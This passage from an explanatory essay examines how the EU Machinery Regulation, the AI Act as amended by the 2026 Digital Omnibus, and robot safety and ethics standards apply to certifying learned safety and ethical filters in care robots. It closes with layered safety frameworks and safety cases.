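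Most ethical norms are outside the regulation's scope, because it defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. A filter that blocks hot cocoa performs a safety function, but one that blocks humiliating remarks doesn't unless the remarks could damage someone's health. The regulation goes slightly beyond injury by requiring designers to address psychological stress from interacting with the machine, which could help a woman who is frightened of being lifted. It also requires that an emergency stop not create additional risks, so a designer can't simply make the robot freeze while she is hanging above the floor.

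### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for high-risk systems, covering risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements were due to apply to AI safety components in machines from August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and changed both that date and the legal route by which the requirements apply.

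The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where those duties no longer apply directly. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by the same date. Caroli (2026) explains in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that the European Parliament had wanted to exempt several other product groups, including toys and medical devices, because they were already heavily regulated. A care robot that counts as a medical device would also have to follow the medical device rules.

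From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, a period that could last more than 18 months, notified bodies will have to assess learned safety functions without binding rules on matters such as training data. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. It adds that the protection will depend on what the Commission eventually writes.

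Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* illustrates the gap with a forklift whose AI fails to detect a colleague and never brakes. The driver and a safety representative have no record that would show them why. The article claims that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act. This criticism is fair on bias and training data, but the regulation does require a record of safety decisions if the braking system counts as self-evolving. That record is for the authorities, however, so the driver would still have a complaint.

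The Omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A system meant solely for convenience or user assistance doesn't qualify, so a supplier might be tempted to market a filter as "assistance". The definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, which limits this loophole for the cocoa filter but not for a filter against insults. *AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital rights network EDRi, objects more broadly that machinery law may address physical safety but wasn't designed for risks to fundamental rights, such as constant monitoring of workers or decisions they can't challenge.

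Some ethical filters may come under the AI Act by another route. The act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, which probably includes judging from a patient's face whether she is frightened. The Omnibus doesn't remove this route for machinery, and the duties apply from 2 December 2027. However, a supplier who has lawfully sold one unit of such a system before then can keep selling the same type without meeting the duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly, which would give a supplier with a mediocre filter a reason not to redesign it.

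### Standards for injury and standards for ethics

Companies can usually choose whether to follow a standard. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told a conference that market pressure still makes companies comply because customers and regulators demand certification, ZDNet Korea reports. In the EU, a product that meets an officially recognised standard is also legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

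| Standard | Subject | Injury or ethics |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | Injury |
| ISO 25785-1 (planned for 2028) | Industrial mobile robots that must balance | Injury |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | AI in safety functions | Injury |
| IEEE 7001 (2021) | Transparency of autonomous systems | Ethics, but only transparency |
| BS 8611 (first published in 2016) | Ethical hazards of robots | Ethics, as guidance |
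| China's 2026 system | Humanoid robots and embodied AI | One of six parts covers safety and ethics |

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and deals with hazards such as an arm striking or crushing a worker. ISO 13482 covers service robots. Neither was designed for a humanoid that falls over when it loses power. The committee behind ISO 25785-1 had trouble agreeing on what a humanoid is, so it grouped robots by this risk of falling, which brings in some four-legged robots. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard, and they aim to publish it around May 2028. The risk also affects ethical filters, because if a filter blocks an action by cutting the power, a balancing robot may fall on the patient the filter was meant to protect.

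The TS 22440 series comes closest to addressing how to certify a learned filter. According to ZDNet Korea, Riccardo Mariani, a vice-president at the chip company Nvidia, told the same conference that the series covers risk analysis, ways an AI system can fail, verification and monitoring. Its requirements depend on the model's complexity and how the system uses it. A network that only proposes movements to a verified safety layer would presumably face lighter requirements than one that makes the final decision. Mariani argued that the task is to measure and manage uncertainty, with designs that detect when a robot has left its intended operating conditions and switch to a backup. These precautions help prevent physical accidents, but they can miss ethical failures, such as a robot insulting a patient while every sensor reading is normal.

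IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users, accident investigators and certifiers. At one level, a user can ask the robot why it just did something and get an immediate answer. A designer can therefore test whether a robot offers a required kind of explanation. But a robot could reach a high level of transparency while behaving badly, and the standard doesn't provide a way to get a faithful answer from a neural network.

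BS 8611, a British standard, applies hazard analysis to ethics. It asks designers to identify ethical hazards, such as deception, loss of privacy and excessive emotional attachment to a robot, and to reduce the risks. This would prompt a supplier to consider humiliation before a patient complained about it. But BS 8611 is only guidance. It sets no numerical limit comparable to one dangerous failure per million hours, and no instrument measures harms such as humiliation.

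China's standard system gives ethics a more official place. Qazinform's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI* reports that more than 120 institutions, companies and users developed the system under a technical committee of the industry ministry. The safety and ethics standards are supposed to apply throughout a robot's life. The article names no ethical requirements, so it gives no reason to think that China would require more proof for a learned filter than other countries do.

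*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) found a similar imbalance in research. Most of the 121 studies it reviewed concentrated on physical safety and gave less attention to standards and to social and ethical questions. The review also found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

### Google DeepMind's layers

Google DeepMind compares its safety framework for robots, which combines semantic, physical and operational safeguards, to a stack of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, but a hazard causes an accident only if it passes through every layer. In one demonstration, a model watches a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies the danger of a shock and calculates the last moment when someone could intervene.

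How much extra layers help depends on whether they fail in the same situations. Suppose three layers each overlook a person in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three fail together once in a million cases. But suppose they share a camera and make all their errors in dim light, which occurs in 2% of cases. Each layer then misses half the people in dim light. Even if those misses are otherwise independent, all three fail together in 2% × ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.25% of cases, or one in 400. The spill that ruins both thermometers causes the same problem, but for learned layers there is no agreed figure like the 2% used here.

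Google DeepMind describes the feature in its framework that stops the robot near people as part of its ongoing research. It warns that the feature isn't guaranteed to be safety-rated, so nobody should assume it meets a performance level such as d. A robot manufacturer could still use it as an extra layer, but it would be a mistake to make it the main evidence that the robot won't hit anyone. A certified laser scanner can provide that evidence, and the learned model can look for hazards that a scanner can't recognise, such as steam.

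The company also tells users that it hasn't tested its models on every make of robot and that they are responsible for using them safely. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer who signs the declaration takes responsibility for the whole robot. If that manufacturer uses another company's model for a safety function, the notified body may ask about the model's training data and earlier failed versions, and only the model's developer may have the answers.

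### Where judgement remains

Nobody can provide a proof about the whole robot, but a safety case can take its place. It restricts its claim about the learned part to what tests can support, and it sets operating limits that keep the robot in the conditions where those tests apply. It can also justify a filter whose reasoning nobody can read, if other evidence shows that the filter's errors are rare enough or that a certified device catches them. But a carefully presented safety case doesn't make up for weak evidence, such as 20 trials with one doll.

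Engineering cannot determine how many scalds a ward should accept. The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to evaluate the risks and decide whether to reduce them further, and a notified body may review the result. A hospital can also ask nurses, patients and parents, who may judge the risks differently from a company that sells robots.

Dignity is harder to assess because the supplier's argument may be incomplete. A supplier could have excellent evidence that its robot knocks before entering, covers patients while washing them and stops when they ask, but the robot could still talk over a confused patient. Assessors of physical hazards face the same problem, but they can consult decades of accident records, while few hospitals keep comparable records of insults.

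A robot that never delivered a drink would do well in a safety case that covered only injuries. The hospital would also need to ask for evidence that the robot brings Mia her cocoa.
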